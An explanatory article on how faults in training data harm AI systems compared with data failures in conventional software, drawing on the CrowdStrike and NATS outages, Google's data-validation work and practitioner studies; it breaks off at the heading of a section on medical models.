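# Training data as a source of failure in AI systems, compared with conventional software

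## How a program learned from data differs from one written by hand

Conventional software follows instructions that people or their tools wrote as code. A trained model is also a program, but its behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers that an algorithm has fitted to examples called training data. A fault in those examples can therefore become a fault in the program. Most of what is now called artificial intelligence (AI), from spam filters to chatbots, has a trained model at its centre and a good deal of conventional software around it. Engineers and regulators have had to ask whether dependence on training data makes AI systems more vulnerable than software written by hand, and how to test for it.

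### How programmers build and check conventional software

A conventional program starts, at least in principle, from a specification, a written statement of what the program must do. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues) gives the example of an online shop. When a customer adds an item to the cart, the program must add an entry to a database table that links the customer to the product. The programmers write code for this, then decide how to handle awkward cases, such as a customer who tries to pay for an empty cart, and write each decision into the code as a rule.

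A tester checks the code by giving it an input and comparing the output with the right answer, which is supplied by a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, gives the example of a program that squares its input. The output for any number *i* must be *i*², so anyone can judge any run. A tester can recognize some faults without a specification. A crash, for example, is nearly always wrong, whatever the program is for.

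Testers also measure code coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Google computes it for a billion lines of code every day, according to *Code coverage at Google*. Google engineers Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) warn that a high percentage does not guarantee good tests. A test can run a line without checking what the line produced. A low percentage is more informative, because it means the tests never ran much of the code.

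When a test fails, a developer reproduces the failure, traces it to the line that caused it and changes that line. Rerunning the old tests then shows whether the change has broken anything else.

Barr and colleagues observe that software practitioners write test plans but "do not often write specifications at all", and that a person frequently has to judge the outputs by eye. Deciding whether an output is correct is therefore a problem for conventional software too, and a fair comparison with AI has to use conventional software as people really build it.

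### How a model learns from examples

This approach doesn't work for some tasks. One example from the same textbook is a phone that has to wake up when someone says "Alexa". The microphone produces roughly 44,000 measurements a second, and nobody knows how to write a rule that turns those numbers into a yes or a no. People can recognize the word, though, so they collect recordings and give each one a label, which is the answer the model should reproduce. The *Introduction* to the textbook's earlier online edition explains that labels sometimes come from existing records (did this patient die within the year?) and sometimes from people whose job is to assign them.

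The developers then choose a flexible program with adjustable parameters, which Zhang and colleagues compare to knobs. The parameters start at random values, so the program is useless at first. A learning algorithm takes some of the examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the program's outputs are from the labels. It works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the loss, and adjusts it accordingly. It repeats this with more examples until the results are good enough, producing a rule that no person wrote.

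Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, go through this loop in several rounds. Developers first gather the data and filter out duplicates and harmful material. Pretraining, the first and largest round, gives the model its broad base of information and takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Later, smaller rounds, called fine-tuning, adapt the model to particular uses.

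*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives unusually full figures. The team's largest model has about 379 billion parameters. In pretraining it learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material. The label is the token that comes next, so whoever wrote the text also unknowingly wrote the labels, and much of this text was written by a program. Another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material followed. The team then trained separate versions for fields such as search and tool use. In this stage, the model attempts a task, a verifier scores the outcome, and the algorithm shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. After merging these versions, the team fine-tuned the result on demonstrations of how to do the work. A mistaken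 sentence on a web page and a mistaken score from the verifier enter this process at different points, but both train the model to treat something wrong as right.

A good result on the training data proves little, because a model can memorise them as a student memorises a practice exam. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training, as a test set, and measure the model on those. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, write out both the quantity that developers want and the one that they can get. They want the probability that the model's answer *h(x)* equals the true answer *c(x)*, for inputs *x* from *D*, the data that the model will meet in future:

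*E(h)* = Pr[*h(x)* = *c(x)*], with *x* from *D*

They can get the share of *m* test examples on which the model's answer matches the label *y*:

*Ê(h)* = (number of test examples with *h(x)* = *y*) / *m*

A learned program's performance on test examples is a good guide to its performance on future data only if there are enough test examples, they resemble the future data, and their labels are correct. Calculating test performance does not show whether these conditions hold.

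The data a system meets in use often differs from the data it was trained on. Engineers call this difference distribution shift, or drift when it grows over time. The textbook gives the hypothetical example of a system for recognising skin cancer that was trained without examples of black skin. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a review of how software development changes when it involves data and models, stresses that drift can silently degrade a system even when its code, training data and model stay the same.

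A change in the proportions of the test data can change a model's measured accuracy, even when every label is right and the arithmetic is correct. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, considers a model that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. With the ratio found in Germany, roughly four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

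The gap between test results and real-world performance can be wider for language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that often perform impressively in tests before release but worse in real conditions. One reason is that some models' training data included the test questions, so the tests don't measure how well those models handle questions they weren't trained on.

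### One wrong label and a threshold that moves

A very small learner can show how a fault in the data reaches the model. Suppose a bank wants to flag fraudulent transfers and has eight past cases. A clerk has labelled the transfers of 2, 4, 6 and 8 thousand legitimate and those of 12, 14, 16 and 18 thousand fraudulent. The learning algorithm sets one parameter, a threshold, midway between the largest legitimate transfer and the smallest fraudulent one. Those are 8 and 12 thousand, so the model flags every transfer above 10 thousand. Suppose also that this threshold is correct, and that the bank's honest customers do send sums up to 10 thousand.

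Suppose the clerk mislabels the transfer of 8 thousand as fraud. The largest transfer labeled legitimate is now 6 thousand and the smallest labeled fraudulent is 8 thousand, so the threshold falls to 7 thousand. The program will flag customers' payments of 8 or 9 thousand, though its code has not changed.

Inspecting the code would not help either. The algorithm has done what its programmer intended, since 7 is midway between 6 and 8. Code coverage is complete whether the label is right or wrong, because the same lines run. Accuracy on the training data is also 100% in both cases.

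That last fact depends on which label is wrong. If the clerk had marked the 2 as fraud instead, the algorithm would have put the threshold midway between 8 and 2, at 5, and the model would have disagreed with three of its eight training labels. Someone would probably have investigated that. The wrong label on the 8 is harder to notice because the 8 is next to the border, so the label is consistent with fraud starting at a slightly lower value.

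Testing could still reveal the fault, but not if the same clerk, who now marks every transfer above 7 thousand as fraud, labels the test set. If the test set contains transfers of 3, 5, 8.5, 9, 13 and 17 thousand, the faulty model matches the clerk's labels on all six and scores 100% accuracy. The sound model, with its threshold at 10 thousand, differs from the clerk on the 8.5 and the 9 and scores only 67%. A bank choosing between the two on these scores would pick the wrong one. If a second person had labelled the six transfers correctly, the sound model would have scored 100% and the faulty one 67%.

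The training data serve as the program's instructions, since changing a label changes what the program does, much as changing a line of code would. They are also the nearest thing to a specification, because the bank has no other document that defines where fraud begins. If it had one, it could have written the threshold into the program and not needed a learner. For testing, Alenezi formally describes the specification of an AI system as a set of evaluation data with measures and pass marks, and a system is acceptable if it reaches those marks on those data. When the clerk's habit has shaped both the training labels and the evaluation labels, the model passes because it reproduces the clerk's error.

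The obvious remedy is an independent written specification, but for many tasks one is hard to obtain. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), on machines with learned parts, gives the example of the requirement to "maintain a safe distance", which has a precise meaning only after someone has spelled out the conditions and the uncertainty. Some methods can test a system without a known right answer, but they cover only part of what testers would like to check. Researchers have also proposed substitutes for code coverage, such as the share of a network's artificial neurons that the tests activate. In Wiesbrock's view, such measures can point to systematic errors but do not show whether the results are valid for the intended use.

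The example exaggerates the effect of a single mistake because its threshold depends on just two transfers. A learner that averages over thousands of cases would hardly change its threshold because of one mislabeled transfer. But if the clerk repeats the same mistake, marking every transfer between 7 and 10 as fraud, more data from the same clerk will only reinforce the wrong threshold.

In this example, repair is easy because correcting the label and retraining returns the threshold to 10. In a deep network, as Wiesbrock points out, a developer who finds a cat classified as a dog cannot locate the error in the code, because there are many parameters and nobody knows what each one means. The developer can correct or add data and retrain, which may also change other answers, or put a conventional rule around the model to catch the bad output.

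### Four questions for each failure

If a programmer had written the bank's rule by hand and typed 7 instead of 10, the customers would have had the same trouble. The two cases differ in how the fault got in and how likely it is to be fixed. These differences become clear from four questions that apply equally to conventional software and trained models.

| Question | Hand-written rule with 7 typed for 10 | Trained model with the 8 labelled as fraud |
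|---|---|---|
| Where did the fault enter? | In a line of code | In a label; the code is correct |
| Did anything signal it? | No, the program runs normally | No, training ends normally |
| Could ordinary tests have found it? | Yes, if the specification says 10 and a test tries a transfer of 8 | Only if the test set has correct labels and includes transfers between 7 and 10 |
| How could it be repaired? | Change the number and rerun the tests | Correct the label, retrain, and check the test labels too |

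The hand-written rule also gives no warning when it is wrong, and if the 7 had been in the specification itself, a tester working from it would have passed the program. In both kinds of software, a program and its test can share a fault. It is an open question how much more often this happens, and how much harder the fault is to find, when both the program and the test come from data.

Few measurements test whether AI systems are more vulnerable to data problems than conventional software, though many people assume they are. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, holds that AI systems depend more on data. Alenezi finds that the direction of the change from conventional software is well established but that its size has not been sufficiently quantified.

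*Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) examined 386 bug reports from 40 open-source systems with learned components. Of the 228 that were real bugs, 47.8% affected the machine-learning part, which takes only about a tenth of development time by an estimate the paper cites. Those bugs also took more separate code changes to fix than the others. These results suggest that the learned part is troublesome, but the study covered faults in the program that builds the model, and 52.2% of the machine-learning bugs appeared as crashes. A wrong label that a clerk enters in the training data causes no crash and would hardly have figured in the study.

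Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, sorted 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three tools in which a language model writes and edits software. They traced 37.3% to ordinary engineering errors in configuration, integration or the interfaces between programs. But they generally do not count a wrong answer from the model as a bug, and they note that users rarely report one. Such counts mostly capture failures that somebody notices, so they do not show how often bad training data do harm.

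Conventional programs also depend on data. They read settings, tables and updates while they run, and a bad file can change what they do or stop them, even if nobody has changed the code.

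## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024: a data failure in conventional software

On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to the Windows computers that run its software. Microsoft estimated that the file crashed about 8.5 million of them, though nobody had changed the program itself. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after about 78 minutes, but repairing the computers took days.

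### How a 21st field crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the outage came from a conventional component of the sensor that compares activity on the computer with patterns written by the company's engineers. The sensor also contains trained models, but these are separate and played no part in the outage.

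Attackers change their methods faster than a company can release new software, so CrowdStrike splits detection between code and data. Code in the sensor collects a fixed set of facts about an event, called inputs. CrowdStrike sends detection patterns later in data files called channel files, and the sensor's Content Interpreter checks the inputs against these patterns. This lets an engineer add a new detection without changing the code. CrowdStrike classes the patterns as configuration data and says they are "not code".

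In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of detection for attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism that programs use to exchange messages. The company delivered the patterns for it in Channel File 291. A definitions file specified 21 input fields for each pattern, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 inputs.

For five months this did no harm. Every pattern had a wildcard in its 21st field, which matches any value, so the interpreter never read a 21st input. On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out two more patterns, one of which had a specific criterion in that field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a pipe, the interpreter read one entry past the end of its list of 20 memory addresses, an error called an out-of-bounds read. The number stored there was not a valid address, and when the interpreter tried to use it, the computer crashed. In an ordinary program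 such an error would have ended only that program, but this part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an invalid read crashes the whole machine.

The mismatch had got past a series of checks:

| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor from its source code | The build tools did not compare the number of fields with the number of inputs |
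| Twelve automated test cases | All had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| A stress test | Its pattern accepted any value |
| The first patterns sent to customers | All had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| The Content Validator, which checks new channel files | It relied on the definitions file, which listed 21 fields |
| A check in the interpreter just before the read | It caught only empty addresses, and this one held a stray number |

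Code coverage would not have helped much. Any test with a real criterion in some other field would have run the line that fetches an input, so a coverage tool would have marked that line as tested. Microsoft's certification of the sensor could not have caught the fault either, because those tests use the channel files that exist at the time.

Withdrawing the file protected the machines that had not yet received it. Machines that already had it could crash again before fetching a corrected file, because the sensor loads early during start-up. Technicians often had to start these machines in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. By July 29, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been the week before the outage. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

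On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike wrote a build-time check that compares the two input counts. The check found no other type of detection with the same mismatch. On July 25 the company added a bounds check, which stops the interpreter from reading past the end of its list. It also supplied the missing 21st input, corrected the validator and wrote tests that put a real criterion in every field.

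CrowdStrike also changed how it releases patterns. Previously, it tested each new type of detection with its first pattern, and later patterns only had to pass the validator. Now it tests every pattern and releases it to larger and larger groups of machines, and customers can choose when to take it. These changes matter more than the bounds check for faults that nobody has anticipated.

Calling this a data failure needs some qualification, because the faults were in the code. The code supplied too few inputs and did not check the length of the list, and these faults had been there since February. Channel File 291 matched its own definition and only exposed them, unlike the bank's wrong label, which was itself the fault.

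### A valid flight plan that stopped air traffic computers

A similar failure occurred in Britain on August 28, 2023, when a single valid flight plan shut down the system that processes flight plans for NATS, the company that runs most UK air traffic control. An independent panel reconstructed the events in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

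The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. A European system had converted it to a standard format and added extra waypoints, the named positions that mark out a route. The British system then had to identify the part of the route in UK airspace. It found the entry point and searched for an exit, accepting only waypoints that also appeared in the plan the airline had filed. It rejected two that did not. The next was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The filed plan also contained the code DVL, but there it referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

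The program now had a flight that left the UK long before entering it. It raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep corrupt data away from the controllers. A backup system took over, ran the same software on the same plan and disconnected itself too, so both systems were offline within about 20 seconds.

Staff then had to enter plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so. Automatic processing resumed after almost six hours. Nobody reported a safety incident directly caused by the failure, but it disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

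NATS had foreseen duplicate names, and its design document required the software to handle them, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left out the necessary logic. The panel would have expected testing against the specification to reveal the omission. Both companies replied that nobody could reasonably have found such a rare combination in advance, and more than 15 million plans had gone through without it. NATS later discovered that the 2018 version of the software contained another check, which would have set the plan aside for a person to deal with. That check disappeared when the supplier rewrote the program in 2021.

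### The objection that all software depends on data

Failures like these support a strong objection to treating AI as a special case. Engineers often design conventional programs to take much of their behaviour from data. The patterns in Channel File 291 were effectively instructions, since changing a pattern changes what the sensor blocks. On this view, a file of trained parameters is a very large configuration file. AI then needs no separate theory, and anyone worried about bad data should improve how all software handles data.

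Plenty of evidence supports the first part of this argument. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025), a British professional network for safety engineers, has collected 38 incidents in which data may have played a part. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program wrote a file in pound-force seconds and another read the numbers as newton seconds, a unit smaller by a factor of 4.45. In 2017 a Russian weather satellite failed to reach its orbit. The deputy prime minister said its rocket had been set up for a launch from Baikonur, although it was launched from Vostochny. In 2015 an Airbus with the wrong runway coordinates in its navigation database landed partly off the runway in Kathmandu.

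The collection shows that bad data was harming people in systems without a trained model, but it can't show how common such failures are. The club accepted its references without checking them, some of the entries are really coding errors, and one, the Battle of Agincourt, predates computers.

Conventional engineering had not solved the problem before AI arrived either. *Data integrity*, a study of data in safety systems, surveyed industrial practice and found little consistency in how developers prepared their data. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) still urges engineers to treat data as a "first-class citizen" in safety analysis, separate from software and hardware. Its foreword discusses railway signal layouts and the images used to train a tumour detector as parts of the same problem.

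So dependence on data does not by itself distinguish AI from other software. Anyone defending the distinction has to argue that data faults are easier to find and fix in conventional software than in AI.

### How far the reply holds

The CrowdStrike outage fits that argument well. The format was written down, so a program could have caught the fault by comparing 21 with 20. No such comparison can check a label that marks a transfer as fraudulent. The failure was also impossible to overlook, and it recurred under the same conditions. Engineers could see from a crashed machine's memory record which instruction had failed and which entry it had been trying to read. The bounds check rules out that particular read for every future channel file, whatever patterns the file contains. For some critical software, engineers go further and prove before release that no such error can occur.

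Each of these points is weaker than it looks. An obvious failure can still be hard to diagnose. At NATS, the flight plan that caused the failure stayed at the front of a queue, so the system received it again and shut down every time engineers reconnected it. Although the fault was reproducible, they took more than four hours to call the supplier, which estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. CrowdStrike's fault also had several parts. The crash happened at one instruction, but the company listed six findings, including the missing count check in the build tools and the lack of a staged release.

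The bounds check also checks only the format of the data. A pattern with the right number of fields could still describe a harmless program, and the sensor would then block that program on thousands of machines without any technical error. Such a pattern is much like a wrong label in training data, because its format is correct but its content is wrong. CrowdStrike expects its staged releases to catch sudden rises in false alarms as well as crashes.

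The most serious weakness is that many conventional data faults make no noise at all. Several of the cases collected by the Safety-Critical Systems Club ran for a long time while the software appeared to work:

- In 2020 English health officials passed COVID-19 results through an old Excel format that holds 65,536 rows. Excel discarded the rest without a warning, and 15,841 positive results went missing from a week of national totals. Contact tracers did not reach the people those patients had met.
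- On the Cambrian railway lines in Wales in 2017, a software reset left trains without their temporary speed restrictions, some of which protected pedestrians at level crossings. Six trains completed their journeys before the driver of a seventh noticed.
- A Los Angeles hospital reset a CT scanner in 2008 and misunderstood one of its default settings. Over 18 months it gave 206 patients about eight times the intended dose of radiation. The error came to light when a patient reported losing patches of hair.
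- Washington State reprogrammed its calculation of prison sentences in 2002 and released more than 2,000 people too early over 13 years. This was a coding error, but it was just as quiet. The family of an assault victim found it by working out the attacker's release date by hand.

Machine-learning pipelines often fail silently, but these cases show that conventional software can too. In each of them, as in the CrowdStrike outage, the right answer existed outside the faulty system, whereas the bank in the fraud example had no such reference. Officials could count the test results in the original file, the hospital knew what dose it had meant to give, and the law fixed the length of a prison sentence. Nobody had made the comparison, but once somebody did, the correct figure was not in dispute, and the repair could be limited to the setting or rule that was wrong.

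Engineers of conventional software do not always have an outside reference to check it against either. In 2016, as the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander descended to Mars, its parachute set off a faster motion than the lander's sensor could measure. The resulting error caused the software to register that the craft had landed, and it released the parachute too early. Investigators blamed both the handling of the sensor's signal and the engineers' model of the parachute's behavior, which had failed to predict the motion. A software test based on that model would have contained the same mistake.

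## Google's production systems: data dependencies that no compiler checks

Bad data can make conventional software fail silently too, so silent failure alone doesn't justify treating AI differently. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, argues more specifically that systems with learned parts carry all the technical debt of ordinary code, plus another kind that comes from data. Technical debt is Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra maintenance a team faces later when it takes shortcuts to build software quickly. Reviewing the code doesn't reveal the debt that comes from data, because it lies in the connections between systems.

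### Why compilers catch missing code but not missing data

When one part of a program uses a function in another part, the code names that function. In many languages a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, checks that the function receives the right kinds of values. A linker, which joins the compiled parts, checks that the function exists. If a programmer deletes a function that other code still needs, the build fails before anyone runs the program, and the error message names the missing function.

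A compiler cannot check how much a model depends on a column of data, because the code only loads the table and the learning algorithm works out how much each column matters. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company replacing its product numbers. During the changeover, engineers feed the model both old and new numbers. New products have only a new number, but the model keeps relying on the old numbers for some older products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. The program still builds and runs because the column still exists, but the column is empty, and the model's predictions for those older products may be badly wrong.

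The old numbers added little to the model's accuracy, so the team could have removed them safely before they became a problem. Engineers can find such inputs by leaving out one input at a time and measuring how much accuracy falls. Few teams will do this often if the model has hundreds of inputs and takes days to train.

Conventional software has a similar gap wherever it reads data. CrowdStrike's build tools did not detect the missing 21st input, but the numbers of fields and inputs were both recorded, so a simple check could compare them. With a trained model, there is often no record of which inputs it needs or what values they should have.

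### How a change in one place spreads

Programmers usually limit the effects of a change by dividing a program into modules with fixed interfaces. This is hard with a learned model, because a learning algorithm sets all the parameters together. Sculley and colleagues call the result "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model has two inputs that always have the same value, and the algorithm gives each a weight of 0.5. If engineers remove one and retrain, the weight of the other rises to 1. An error in the remaining input now has twice the effect on the prediction, although nobody has changed that input.

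Correcting an error in the input data can break a model that was trained with the error. Suppose the bank learns its fraud threshold from past transfers, but its payments system reports every amount 10% too low. The transfers of 8 and 12 thousand are recorded as 7.2 and 10.8 thousand, so the model learns a threshold of 9 thousand. This threshold works because a recorded 9 thousand is really 10 thousand. When the payments team corrects the error, perhaps without knowing that the model exists, the model starts flagging honest customers' transfers of between 9 and 10 thousand. One remedy is to keep using a frozen copy of the old input until someone has tested the new version, but the copy goes out of date and the bank has to maintain both versions.

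Engineers sometimes create this problem themselves. If they have a model for private customers and need one for businesses, the quick solution is to train a second model that corrects the output of the first. Because the second model is fitted to the first model's errors, improving the first can make the combined result worse. After several layers of corrections, a team may be unable to improve any single model without harming the whole system. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade.

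Other teams can also depend on a model without telling its owners, because models often write their scores to files or logs that others can read. If the bank's card department starts using the fraud score to set credit limits, retraining the fraud model will change credit limits too. The paper calls such users undeclared consumers and recommends restricting access to the scores.

Finally, a model can influence the data it later learns from. If the bank blocks every transfer its model flags, it may never find out which were honest, and its next training set will lack those corrections. Letting a few flagged transfers through at random would help. Some feedback loops are harder to see because the systems share no code or files. Two investment companies' models can affect each other through the stock market, so a bug in one changes the prices the other responds to.

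These mechanisms are plausible, but Sculley and colleagues do not count how often they cause trouble, and they concede that technical debt has no strict measure. Their most dramatic example, the $465 million that the trading firm Knight Capital lost in 45 minutes, apparently came from obsolete code, not data. In a talk to reliability engineers, McGlohon (2021) cited a study of fifteen years of outages and listed the usual causes of failure in production machine learning as badly checked releases, overload and unexpected interactions between systems, none of them specific to machine learning. But outage records, like bug counts, leave out failures that nobody notices, such as the slow decline that worried Sculley and colleagues. At the same conference, Google's Todd Underwood (2021) warned in *ML Outage Fable* that the quality of a model's output is hard to monitor, so many incidents are "detected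 first in public".

### Checking data against a schema

Google had tools for some of these problems before 2015. TensorFlow's *Towards ML Engineering* (2020) describes Sibyl, a platform that Google ran for about 14 years. Sibyl validated data and looked for differences between the data used in training and the data used in serving, when a finished model answers real requests. Its successor, TensorFlow Extended (TFX), does the same. These checks matter because errors in the input data can cancel out any gain from a better algorithm, as Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues explain in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019).

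*TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) explains how the checks work. The system computes statistics for each column, such as how many rows have a value, the average and the most common entries. It then compares the data with a schema, a written description of what each column should contain. The schema can specify the type of value, the share of rows that must have one, and the permitted range or list of values. TFX generates the first schema from a sample of the data, and the engineers maintain it after that. When the data don't match the schema, the engineers get an alert with a suggested fix and decide whether the data are wrong or the schema should be updated because the world has changed.

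A schema gives data some of the protection that a compiler gives code. How much depends on the fault. Suppose the bank's model has its correct threshold of 10 and expects amounts in thousands of dollars. One night the payments system switches to millions of dollars and keeps the same column name. Here are six transfers, of which the last two are fraudulent:

| Actual transfer | Value before the switch | Value after the switch | Flagged before | Flagged after |
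|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 3 | 0.003 | No | No |
| $5,000 | 5 | 0.005 | No | No |
| $7,000 | 7 | 0.007 | No | No |
| $9,000 | 9 | 0.009 | No | No |
| $13,000 | 13 | 0.013 | Yes | No |
| $17,000 | 17 | 0.017 | Yes | No |

The model no longer flags anything. Honest customers won't complain, since the bank is not blocking their payments. If the schema requires every row to have a number between 0 and 200, all six new values pass.

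A distribution check would catch the switch because it looks at the whole column. Sort the values into three groups: below 1, from 1 to 10, and above 10. Let *pᵢ* be the share of transfers in group *i* before the switch and *qᵢ* the share after it. A simple measure of the difference is the largest change in any group:

*d* = max |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

The shares were 0, 4/6 and 2/6 before the switch and are 1, 0 and 0 after it. The largest change is 1, the highest value possible, so any sensible limit would trigger an alert.

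Now suppose the payments system had switched from thousands of dollars to thousands of euros, at 1.10 dollars to the euro. The six values become roughly 2.7, 4.5, 6.4, 8.2, 11.8 and 15.5. Each stays in its group, so *d* is 0 and the check passes. But a fraudulent transfer of $10,500 would arrive as about 9.5, and the model would let it through.

Narrower groups might catch the change of currency, but they would also set off alerts on paydays and before holidays. Baylor and colleagues found such limits hard to tune, because some change in the data is normal. They also found that users tend to switch off checks that produce many false alerts or alerts they can't understand. An engineer knows how to respond to an out-of-range value, but not to a message that a statistical distance has passed some limit.

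### The missing inputs at Google Play

Comparing training data with serving data revealed a problem with the model that ranks apps on the home page of Google's app store, Google Play, which had over a billion active users. The model's training set typically contains hundreds of billions of examples. When the team moved the model to TFX, it compared the training data with the serving logs from the same day and found a few inputs that were always present in training but always missing from the logs. The model had apparently learned to use information that it did not receive when ranking apps for visitors.

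The team removed the difference and tested the result in an A/B experiment, which compares two versions of a system on live visitors. The install rate on the store's main landing page rose by 2%. Before the fix, the store had recommended apps without crashing, but less well than it could have. A test set drawn from the training data would probably have missed the fault because it would have contained the same inputs.

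This is unusually good evidence because an experiment measured the harm the data fault was causing. But it is one success at one company, chosen for a paper about the tool that found the fault, and Baylor and colleagues do not report how often the same comparison found nothing.

Engineers can also prevent some of these differences. TFX stores the data preparation steps with the trained model, so that training and serving use the same steps. Alenezi describes feature stores, which are collections of input definitions shared by training and serving, as removing the differences "by construction". Sharing a definition prevents two pieces of code from calculating the same input differently, but it doesn't help when the definition reads a column whose units have changed.

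When TFX first offered automatic checks of each new model before release, no Google product team had asked for them, and few turned them on after hearing what they did. The checks used computing time and could hold back a new model. Teams became eager to use them after a failure that the checks would have prevented, and Google planned to turn them on by default.

According to *PrismaDV* (2026), industry now widely uses automatic data tests such as Google's TensorFlow Data Validation, Amazon's Deequ and Great Expectations. Corrupted data still often passes through systems unnoticed until something fails.

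### What practitioners say about data problems

Many teams had no platform like Google's. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who built AI systems in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Their projects were in areas such as health, farming, credit and wildlife protection. The researchers were looking for what they call data cascades, in which an early problem with data causes a growing series of problems later. Of the 53, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a project. There were four main causes:

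- **Changes in the physical world (54.7%).** In an Indian road-safety project, a slight movement of a camera was enough to make the system miss traffic violations.
- **Too little knowledge of the field (43.4%).** A team in India predicted where poachers would strike, and the patrollers objected that the locations were wrong. Most of the past attacks turned out to be missing from the data.
- **Conflicting priorities (32.1%).** People collecting data for a wildlife project often forgot to reset a GPS app, which then recorded a position every hour when the model needed one every five minutes.
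- **Poor documentation (20.8%).** A robotics team lost four months of data after collaborators changed its format without understanding how the team used it.

Cascades that began in the physical world could take two or three years to discover. The researchers thought that most cascades were avoidable and put much of the blame on incentives. People get publications and jobs for building models, but little recognition for careful work on data.

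The study is much better evidence of how cascades develop than of how common they are. The 92% is the share of interviewees who described a cascade, as the researchers classified their answers, and does not measure how many projects fail. The researchers found participants through developer communities, professional networks and personal contacts, and the interviews were largely about data problems. They could not watch anyone at work because of the pandemic. They also chose fields where good data is scarce and interviewed no comparison group of conventional software developers, who might well have described similar problems.

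A schema would have caught some of these problems. For example, a rule that positions must be no more than five minutes apart would have exposed the GPS setting on the first day. Schema rules would not have revealed the missing poaching attacks, because every attack that was in the table could have been recorded correctly.

### Compiler-like checks and silent faults in 2026

Sculley and colleagues wanted tools that could trace data dependencies before a program runs, and noted that few existed. *Are We Lost in the Woods?* (Meijer, Ohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent attempt. The tool analyzes code that trains a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. It traces the data through the code and checks each step against 46 rules. One rule catches scripts that prepare the training and validation data differently. For example, a script may number the categories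 in a column separately for each dataset, so that the same category can get two different numbers. For rules that depend on the data, the tool needs only summary statistics, so it can work when the data is confidential.

The researchers ran the tool on scripts from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. They left out one very common fault, the failure to specify a setting that makes results repeatable. The tool still found faults in 10% of 5,563 scripts when it checked only the code. It found faults in 18% of a sample of 451 scripts from the same collection when it could also use the data. Two reviewers examined 37 of its reports, reached a firm verdict on 31 and confirmed 29. Competition scripts are not commercial systems, and some of the faults, such as using far more trees than necessary, only waste computing time. Still, the gap between checking code and checking data is narrower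 than in 2015, at least for one type of model.

Software faults can also be silent. *Ekka* (2026) collected 90 silent errors from vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running large language models. These errors arose in the programs themselves, so cleaner training data would not have prevented them.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 public AI incidents and found that no monitoring alert had fired in 19 of them. People discovered those failures through audits, manual reviews or complaints. All 36 incidents had documented harm, so the share is weak evidence about AI failures in general.

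### Data that is well formed but wrong

Most of these checks compare data with a rule or with other data, either of which can contain the same fault. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems*, reviewed 27 studies of AI in machines such as vehicles and industrial equipment. Eleven dealt with monitoring a system in operation. Only three dealt with protecting the training data or later model updates from corruption, and none covered the whole path from collecting data to using the model.

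A fault that enters before training can become part of the baseline against which a monitor judges new data. In one simulation of an aircraft's hydraulic system, a sensor drifted slowly while the model continued to train on its readings, and the share of real faults the model caught fell from 91.1% to 78.3%. A monitor that treats those readings as normal could miss the drift. Gopinath and colleagues combined several studies to describe this pattern, and no single study has shown all of it. Schemas carry a similar risk. If TFX drafts a schema from a sample already in the wrong units, the draft will describe those units as normal unless an engineer notices.

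Independent reference data or a second sensor can expose such a fault. Provenance, a record of where data came from and what was done to it, helps engineers trace a fault once they suspect one, but it doesn't prove that the values are right.

The bank's mislabelled transfer would pass all of these checks. The amount, 8 thousand, is a number within the permitted range, and "fraud" is one of the two permitted labels. The error raises the number of fraud examples from four to five out of eight, but a real increase in fraud could do the same. The provenance record would correctly show which clerk entered the label and when. One of Sambasivan's interviewees faced this problem with real insurance claims, estimating that 10% to 15% of the past decisions in the data were wrong and seeing no way to go back and correct them. The bank can still check its label by asking the customer who sent the 8 thousand.

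## Medical models that failed outside the hospitals that trained them

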